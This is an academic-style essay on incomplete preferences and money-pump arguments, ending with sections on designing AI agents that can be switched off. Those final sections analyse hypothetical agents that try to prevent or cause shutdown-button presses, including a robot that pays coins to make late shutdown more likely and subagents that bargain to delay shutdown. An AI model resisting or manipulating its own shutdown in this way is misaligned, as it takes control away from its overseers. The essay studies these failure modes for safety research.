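An agent that has forgotten its plan may still be able to work out what to do. Suppose the collector is at node 2 of the single-souring tree, choosing between the album and the egg less $1, and remembers the whole tree but not what they planned. If they usually adopt maximal plans, they probably planned to take the album, since no other maximal plan passes through node 2. Gustafsson denies that turning down the egg could make it irrational to choose the egg less $1, but the collector is using the earlier choice only as evidence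 of what they planned.

At node 3 of the Precaution Money Pump, two maximal plans remain possible, one leading to the egg and the other to the album. The collector can't tell which they adopted, but either plan is safe. In a tree without chance events, an agent that remembers the tree can therefore always replace a forgotten plan.

Chance events make memory more important. Suppose the coin lands heads, and a collector looks into Hare's boxes and sees the egg plus $1 in one and the album in the other. Each choice is part of some maximal plan. If they can't remember which plan they made, they may take the album now, though they would have taken the egg after tails. Remembering the decision tree doesn't help, because the fault lies in the combination of their actual choice and the one they would have made after tails. They need a note of the plan, or a standing rule such as taking whatever comes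 with a dollar.

A collector who has forgotten the tree as well is worse off. At node 2 they see an album and an egg with a $1 charge, and don't know that they could have had the egg for free. Similarly, if Sally forgets that she refused Bet 1, she has no reason to treat Bet 2 differently from a bet offered on its own, and she may pass up a certain $5 without knowing it.

Forgetting would not matter in this way to an agent whose preferences satisfied all the axioms of expected utility theory. Its best choice at a node depends only on what lies ahead, so it doesn't need to recall what it planned or turned down. But a collector with a good memory can have the same gaps in their preferences as a forgetful one and lose nothing. Even the forgetful collector's preferences don't force the loss, since they also permit taking the album.

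## Whether keeping a plan completes one's preferences

A collector who remembers their plans and keeps to maximal ones will always take the album over the egg less $1 after turning down the free egg. To an observer, this looks just like preferring the album to the egg less $1. If it is the same thing, the collector has avoided losing the dollar by giving up the incompleteness that resolute choice was meant to defend.

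### Changing one's preferences to fit the plan

In the revision version of resolute choice, the agent explicitly fills the gap in its preferences by changing them to fit its plan. A collector who plans to keep the egg in the Precaution Money Pump comes to prefer the egg to every other outcome in the decision tree, including the album less $1, and so turns down all four offers.

Gustafsson thinks a collector who has to give up the gap to avoid paying has conceded the argument. He says the same about experiments in which people avoid being pumped indefinitely. In his view, those who escape by revising their preferences have learned the lesson of the money-pump argument. Revising one's preferences, like binding oneself, is also an extra option at node 1, so an exploiter can charge for it.

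Gustafsson distinguishes having a gap between two options from never having compared them. He uses this distinction to answer the possible reply that the collector had never compared the egg with the album less $1, and formed a view only on reaching node 4. He takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options in one's mind if one compared them, much as a calculator can add two numbers without having stored the sum. An agent has a gap only if it would rank neither option at least as high as the other even after comparing them.

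This answer seems right, but it also helps the defender. If preferences are dispositions to rank options, taking the album because they planned to does not make a collector prefer it. Asked to compare the album with the egg less $1, they would still rank neither above the other. The Conservative Approach changes what the collector does without changing this disposition, so it differs from the revision version even when both lead to the same choices.

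Chang holds that when two options are on a par, a person can create a new reason for one of them by committing to it. This is possible only when their other reasons don't settle the choice, so it would not help someone who had wrongly decided to go to Paris. On this view, a collector who commits to the egg and comes to prefer it is responding correctly to a new reason. The earlier gap in their preferences was not a fault, because it was a correct response to the reasons they had then.

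That would answer the charge that revising one's preferences concedes the argument. But it defends only people who commit themselves, just as a preference for keeping plans protects only people who have it. The new reason also has the same problem as that preference. If it never outweighs the other reasons, the preferences based on it form a cycle. If it can outweigh them, the collector may have to give up a significant sum of money to keep a commitment about an egg.

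### A policy or a preference

Thornley's rule against choosing an option after turning down a preferred one raises the same question. In an online discussion of the rule, a critic asked him how adopting a policy of always choosing B over A− differs from coming to prefer B to A−. Thornley answered that this depends on what we mean by a preference. If preferring B to A− just means reliably choosing B over A−, there is no difference. But we could also require, for example, that an agent that prefers B to A− take opportunities to make B more likely and A− less likely. An agent with the policy need not do that.

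To test this, suppose the collector can't put an exact price on the album. It might be worth anything from $5 less than the egg to $5 more, and the collector prefers one option to another only if it is better at every value in this range. After turning down the egg, they have to choose between two lotteries. One gives a 90% chance of the album and the other a 50% chance, and both otherwise give the egg less $1.

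| If the album is worth | 90% lottery, compared with keeping the egg | 50% lottery, compared with keeping the egg |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $5 more than the egg | $4.40 better | $2.00 better |
| $5 less than the egg | $4.60 worse | $3.00 worse |

The collector has a preferential gap between the two lotteries, and between each lottery and the egg, so a maximal plan may include either lottery. Someone who had come to prefer the album to the egg less $1 would choose the 90% lottery and pay a little to get it. The collector's policy and the corresponding preference therefore lead to different behaviour.

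Another participant asked whether an exploiter could use lotteries like these to defeat the policy. The exploiter can't if the collector compares whole plans. A lottery with less than a one-in-six chance of the album is worse than the egg at every value in the range, so no maximal plan includes it.

Thornley adds that even if preferring something just means reliably choosing it, it matters when the agent acquires the preference. An agent following his rule acts as though its preferences were complete only once it has, for every pair of options with a preferential gap between them, turned down something it prefers to one of the two. This might take a very long time or never happen.

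### What an observer can tell

Suppose an agent with transitive preferences follows a maximal plan once, in a finite decision tree with no chance events. Whatever it does, we can explain its behaviour by complete preferences.

The plan leads to some outcome X, and the agent prefers no other available outcome to X. We can add to the agent's actual preferences a preference for X over every available outcome that has a gap with X. This cannot create a cycle, because each new preference ranks X above another outcome, and a cycle would need a chain of old preferences ranking one of those outcomes at least as high as X. By transitivity, the agent would already have ranked that outcome at least as high as X, so there would have been no gap between them. We can then fill any remaining gaps consistently. In the completed preferences, no available outcome ranks above X, and an agent with those preferences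 could have made all the same choices.

Thornley suggests a test that seems to avoid this problem. Suppose an agent is offered the egg or the album and takes the egg. It then agrees to swap the egg for the album, but refuses to swap the album for the egg plus $1. An agent indifferent between the egg and the album would have accepted the last offer. But if the agent foresaw all three offers, its behaviour fits a completion with the album at the top, since it could take the egg first and still end up with the album. The test works only if the agent treats each offer as a separate choice.

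We therefore need to know what the agent does in more than one situation. If we know that the collector prefers the egg to the egg less $1, two observations are enough:

| Situation | What the collector does | If their preferences were complete |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single-souring pump | Turns down the egg, then takes the album | The album is at least as preferred as the egg |
| A fresh choice between the album and the egg less $1 | Takes the egg less $1 | The egg less $1 is at least as preferred as the album |

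By transitivity, the egg less $1 would be at least as preferred as the egg, which is false. So no complete and transitive preferences over these objects fit both observations. A plan-keeper with a gap can make both choices, because in the fresh choice they have no plan to take the album.

The two situations must be alternatives rather than stages of a single series. A collector who knew they would face both, and keep what they got from each, would see that these choices meant paying $1 for an album and an egg. They could have had both items for free, so no maximal plan includes this combination. An observer could avoid the problem by testing identical copies of the agent or by resetting it between trials, which is easier with software than with people.

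We can also test for a gap by slightly improving one of two permissible options. If the other remains permissible, the agent has a gap between them. Sami Petersen, who in 2023 proposed a rule similar to Thornley's, gives the example of an agent choosing from A, A+ and B. It prefers A+ to A and has a gap between B and each of them, so it may choose A+ or B. If it chooses B, we can't conclude that it prefers B to A+, because it might choose A+ next time. We also can't conclude that it is indifferent between them. An indifferent agent would have to choose an improved version of B if we replaced A with it, but this agent might still choose A+.

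Both tests assume that the agent has stable preferences and makes no mistakes. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that people who must choose between incomparable options may reverse their choice when offered the same pair again. A machine that learns from these choices and assumes that people can always rank their options will treat such people as imperfectly rational.

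We can sometimes tell gaps from errors by comparing how often a person overlooks the same improvement in different choices. Suppose the likelihood of an error depends only on how much better one option is than the other. A collector who is indifferent between the egg and the album should then overlook an extra dollar as often when choosing between two eggs as when choosing between an egg and an album. If the collector never overlooks the dollar with two eggs but overlooks it half the time with an egg and an album, carelessness is a poor explanation.

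### Wentworth and Petersen on trammelling

Petersen's rule permits a plan only if the agent prefers no other available plan to it now and preferred none to it at an earlier node. Petersen proved that, under fairly general conditions, an agent following this rule neither accepts a sure loss nor passes up a sure gain. The next question was whether the rule leads to trammelling, in which repeated choices shrink the set of options the agent regards as permissible. If the set shrank far enough, the agent would act as though its preferences were complete.

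Petersen argued that there is no trammelling when the agent knows its decision tree. A hungry and thirsty mule might be unable to compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking towards one, we can predict which it will reach, but this doesn't show that it preferred that one. Similarly, an agent that has adopted a plan becomes predictable without any further narrowing of its options.

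John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, replied that this just moves all the trammelling to the start. The agent somehow picks one of several permissible plans, then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Wentworth didn't see why it should matter, for practical purposes, that the agent could have picked a different plan. Petersen answered with the choice from A, A+ and B. A+ is still permissible for an agent that picks B, so we can't treat the agent as having complete preferences even at the moment it chooses a plan.

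Wentworth's point is stronger than the example of the mule suggests, because a plan may cover many choices, and these have to fit together. Suppose the collector has a gap between having an egg and having any sum from $100 to $200, and would value a second egg just as they value the first. One shop sells an egg for $120, and another sells an identical egg for $180. In either shop, taken alone, the collector may buy or refuse. If they know about both shops in advance, one of the four plans is ruled out:

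| Plan | Result | A completion that fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buy neither | No eggs, nothing spent | An egg is worth $110 |
| Buy only the cheaper egg | One egg, $120 spent | An egg is worth $150 |
| Buy both | Two eggs, $300 spent | An egg is worth $190 |
| Buy only the dearer egg | One egg, $180 spent | None |

With a hundred shops, every maximal plan would amount to choosing a cut-off price and buying every egg below it. A collector who planned their whole life in advance would in effect have to stick to one cut-off price for eggs.

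But the collector's preferences still don't determine the price. Any cut-off in the range is permissible, and knocking a dollar off every egg doesn't change that. If we reset the collector and let them plan again, they might choose a different cut-off. An agent with complete preferences would choose the same price again, apart from ties. Wentworth is therefore right about how a plan-keeper behaves in a single run, and Petersen is right that its preferences remain incomplete. Petersen's point is the important one for a defence against Gustafsson, whose argument is about whether the preferences are rational.

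Trammelling does occur when offers come as a surprise. For example, the dealer might surprise the collector by offering to trade the egg for the collector's album and $1. Petersen's rule, extended to such cases, forbids the swap because the collector could have had the egg without paying the $1. The collector must therefore keep the album, despite having a gap between keeping it and making the swap.

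Petersen proved a limit on trammelling. Suppose we can sort all the options into classes so that the agent can compare any two options in the same class, but never options from different classes. The best option in each class then remains permissible, however many surprises the agent meets. If only new routes to the old outcomes appear, there is no trammelling.

This result doesn't apply to the collector, whose options don't divide into such classes. The collector can compare the egg with the egg less $1,000, and the egg less $1,000 with the album, but not the egg with the album. The result is more useful for gaps in preference that remain however much an option is improved.

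### Paying to fill gaps

Even if keeping a plan leaves gaps in an agent's preferences, the agent might want to get rid of those gaps. Wentworth once gave the example of someone who keeps whichever pizza they already have, mushroom or anchovy, and saw nothing wrong with these preferences. He takes this back in *Why Not Subagents?*, where he and David Lorell argue that an agent with incomplete preferences can commit itself to more complete ones that do better even by the original ones.

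Suppose an agent has a mushroom pizza. It can swap mushroom for anchovy, and may then be able to swap anchovy for pepperoni. It prefers pepperoni to mushroom, but has a preferential gap between anchovy and each of the other two. We can think of the agent as a committee of subagents, each with complete preferences, that makes a trade only if no member objects. One member objects to swapping mushroom for anchovy, so the agent never gets pepperoni. The members would do better to agree in advance to make some trades that one of them dislikes, because this would shift some of the probability of ending up with mushroom to pepperoni.

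Thornley replied that the problem is the committee's short-sighted veto. An agent that compares whole plans will see that it can get pepperoni by trading twice, so keeping the mushroom pizza is not a maximal plan. It will therefore make the first swap without filling any gap in its preferences. Wentworth objected that real agents often don't know which trades will be available. Thornley answered that they can treat an uncertain series of trades as a lottery, and avoid any lottery when they prefer another. If an agent is completely unaware of the second trade, it may miss the pepperoni, but then it also has no reason to change its preferences.

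A far-sighted designer might still complete a short-sighted agent's preferences, but Thornley describes a case in which the designer would gain nothing by doing so. The agent will meet one of two situations, which the designer considers equally likely. In both, the agent first chooses between A and B. In the first situation, choosing B leads to an offer of A+, and in the second, choosing A leads to an offer of B+. The agent misses an improvement if it chooses A in the first situation or B in the second. The chance of this is 50% whatever the agent tends to choose, so giving it a preference between A and B would not reduce that chance.

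If the first situation has a 60% chance, making the agent always choose B reduces the chance of missing an improvement to 40%. Giving the agent foresight and a rule for choosing plans reduces it to zero. The argument for completing preferences therefore applies only to agents that can't look ahead, and even for them it depends on which trades are likely.

An agent that keeps its plans and knows its decision tree would never pay to fill a gap in its preferences, because whatever it would do with complete preferences, it can plan to do with its existing ones. One participant in the debate tried to construct a money pump in which the agent buys complete preferences at the start, but withdrew it after realising that the agent would already avoid the bad branch without them.

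Another participant argued that this is no victory, since the only reason we can't improve the agent's plan is that the agent already does what trading subagents would do. Suppose the collector in the two shops has one subagent that values eggs at $110 and another that values them at $190. If the collector were about to buy only the more expensive egg, both subagents would agree to buy the cheaper one instead. But they wouldn't agree on whether to buy neither, one or both. Trading rules out plans that are worse for every subagent, and the disagreement that remains is the gap in the agent's preferences.

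An agent that keeps its plans won't pay to fill gaps in its preferences, but it may not mind if someone fills them for free. Agents usually have a reason to protect their preferences, since with different preferences they would do things they now disprefer. Thornley concedes that this reason doesn't apply to gaps, because whatever an agent chose after filling a gap would be something its present preferences allow. Incomplete preferences don't have to last for the defence of their rationality to succeed, but some practical uses of them require them to last.

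### What the shutdown proposal needs

Thornley's interest in incomplete preferences comes from the problem of designing artificial agents that people can switch off. Such an agent should shut down when someone presses a button, not try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise do its work well. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out a theorem from a 2024 paper by Thornley that shows why this is hard. Under fairly standard assumptions, an agent will try to prevent the button press if it prefers what it expects to happen without the press, and will try to cause the press if it has the opposite preference. The theorem also assumes that the agent cares only about what follows, not about having interfered with the button.

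Indifference would avoid both problems, but a slight improvement to either option would end it. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences. His later work with colleagues, *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025), describes an agent that has one ranking of short futures and another of long futures, but no preference between any short future and any long one, however much either is improved. Its options thus divide by length into the classes that Petersen's result requires.

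The 2025 paper uses "preference" only to describe behaviour, so Wentworth's focus on behaviour is fair. To be safe, the agent must not spend resources on changing when it shuts down, and it isn't enough for the agent to regard several plans as permissible.

Preferential gaps alone don't guarantee that an agent won't pay to make late shutdown more likely. Suppose a robot mining coins will collect 100 if people shut it down late and 10 if they shut it down early, and the two are equally likely. By spending one coin, the robot can make late shutdown 90% likely. An agent that maximises expected coins will pay, because this raises its expected total from 55 to 90, net of the coin spent. A robot with a preferential gap between long and short futures doesn't have to pay, but paying could be part of a maximal plan.

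Wentworth feared an agent that picks a plan when switched on and then stops its operators from interfering with that plan. Petersen agreed that having several permissible plans doesn't make an agent safe, and pointed to the rest of Thornley's proposal, which adds principles for choice under uncertainty. Roughly, the agent must compare its options separately for each shutdown time. A robot that pays to interfere with the button will have 99 coins instead of 100 after a late shutdown, and 9 instead of 10 after an early one. It therefore prefers not to pay, and no maximal plan in this case includes paying. The plan to leave the button alone also specifies what to do if someone presses it, so sticking to the plan doesn't mean defending a particular shutdown time.

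Wentworth's further worry, which is harder to answer, was that the subagents that care about long futures might make a deal with those that care about short ones. The agent would then delay shutdown where long futures are especially valuable and hasten it where short ones are. Suppose the robot doesn't yet know whether it will work at the rich site or a poor one, and the two are equally likely. At the poor site, it would collect 20 coins before a late shutdown and 15 before an early one. It could plan to spend a coin at whichever site it gets, making late shutdown 90% likely at the rich site and early shutdown 90% likely at the poor one.

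| Plan, judged before the robot knows its site | Chance of late shutdown | Average coins if late | Average coins if early |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 60 | 12.5 |
| Interfere at both sites | 50% | 91 | 13.5 |

At the start, interfering is better for each shutdown time. But once the robot knows where it is, interfering costs it a coin whenever it shuts down, so it prefers to leave the button alone. Comparing options separately for each shutdown time therefore violates Independence, and the robot wants to abandon a maximal plan halfway through.

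The outcome depends on the kind of resoluteness the robot has. A robot that follows the Conservative Approach will drop the plan and leave the button alone at both sites. A robot that keeps its plans even against its preferences will interfere. So will one that can bind itself at the start, and it would pay part of a coin to do so. The mild form of plan-keeping that protects the collector doesn't defeat Thornley's proposal in this example, but stronger forms do.

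As a result, the safe robot ends up with an outcome that is worse, by its own initial standards, than another it could have planned for. Petersen's guarantee against passing up sure gains therefore can't simply carry over to robots of this kind. Petersen acknowledged in the exchange that the effect of combining the rule with Thornley's other principles remained to be worked out.

### The cost in performance

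Thorstad argues that gaps between futures of different lengths have serious drawbacks even without these complications. He examines agents that Cullen and colleagues trained in 2026, building on Thornley's work. The agents move around a small grid collecting coins, and can press a button that makes the game last longer. Training rewards them for varying the length of their games and for collecting as many coins as they can in the time they have.

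The researchers score an agent's "neutrality" by how evenly it spreads its choices over the available lengths. If it chooses length l with probability p(l), the score is

−Σ p(l) log₂ p(l).

With two lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, and an agent that chooses one of them 90% of the time scores about 0.47. This is a version of the test by repeated fresh choices. A high score alone is consistent with either a gap or indifference, but if the agent keeps varying the length when one game offers slightly more coins, that indicates a gap rather than indifference.

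"Usefulness" measures the coins an agent collects as a share of the most it could have collected in a game of that length. In one of Thorstad's examples, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses the button, which adds three more. A standard agent presses the button to collect both coins on the grid. A neutral agent presses it only half the time. Both can get a perfect usefulness score, because the measure does not account for the coins an agent misses by choosing a short game.

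Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who decides not to pay their taxes because they will be better off not paying whether or not they go to jail. This reasoning ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. The neutral agent likewise ignores the effect of its choices on how long it can keep collecting coins. As Thorstad notes, Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

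If the long game offers 100 coins and the short one offers 1, a neutral agent that plays both perfectly averages 50.5 coins, while a standard agent gets 100. The number of coins lost grows without limit as the long game offers more. With two lengths, the neutral agent still always gets at least half of what the standard agent gets, but with ten lengths it might get little more than a tenth.

Keeping to a plan can't recover these coins, because the agent loses them by having no preference for the long game. Adding that preference to recover them also gives the agent a reason to prolong the game. The loss is therefore hard to separate from the safety benefit, at least where the same action both improves performance and delays shutdown.

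Thorstad doubts that the drawback is necessary. Thornley's theorem concerns what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it to shut down. Thorstad's dog prefers eating something foul to leaving it, but drops it when told to. An artificial agent that cared about people's wishes might likewise prefer to continue until someone asked it to stop. A request would also be evidence that continuing could do harm. Thornley argues that it would be hard to train agents to dislike interfering with the button. Thorstad replies that this specific training is necessary only if the agents would otherwise ignore even emphatic requests, and the theorem doesn't show that they would.

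Benavoli and colleagues also want agents to respond to the instruction, but by giving it absolute priority. Their agent would prefer obeying a shutdown instruction to disobeying it, however much it could achieve by disobeying, and would consider its other tasks only as far as the instruction allowed. This approach needs no gap between long and short futures, so there is nothing for a plan to complete. The agent would have to learn that the value of shutting down depends on what people have told it to do, which Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge is hard to learn from data about people's preferences.
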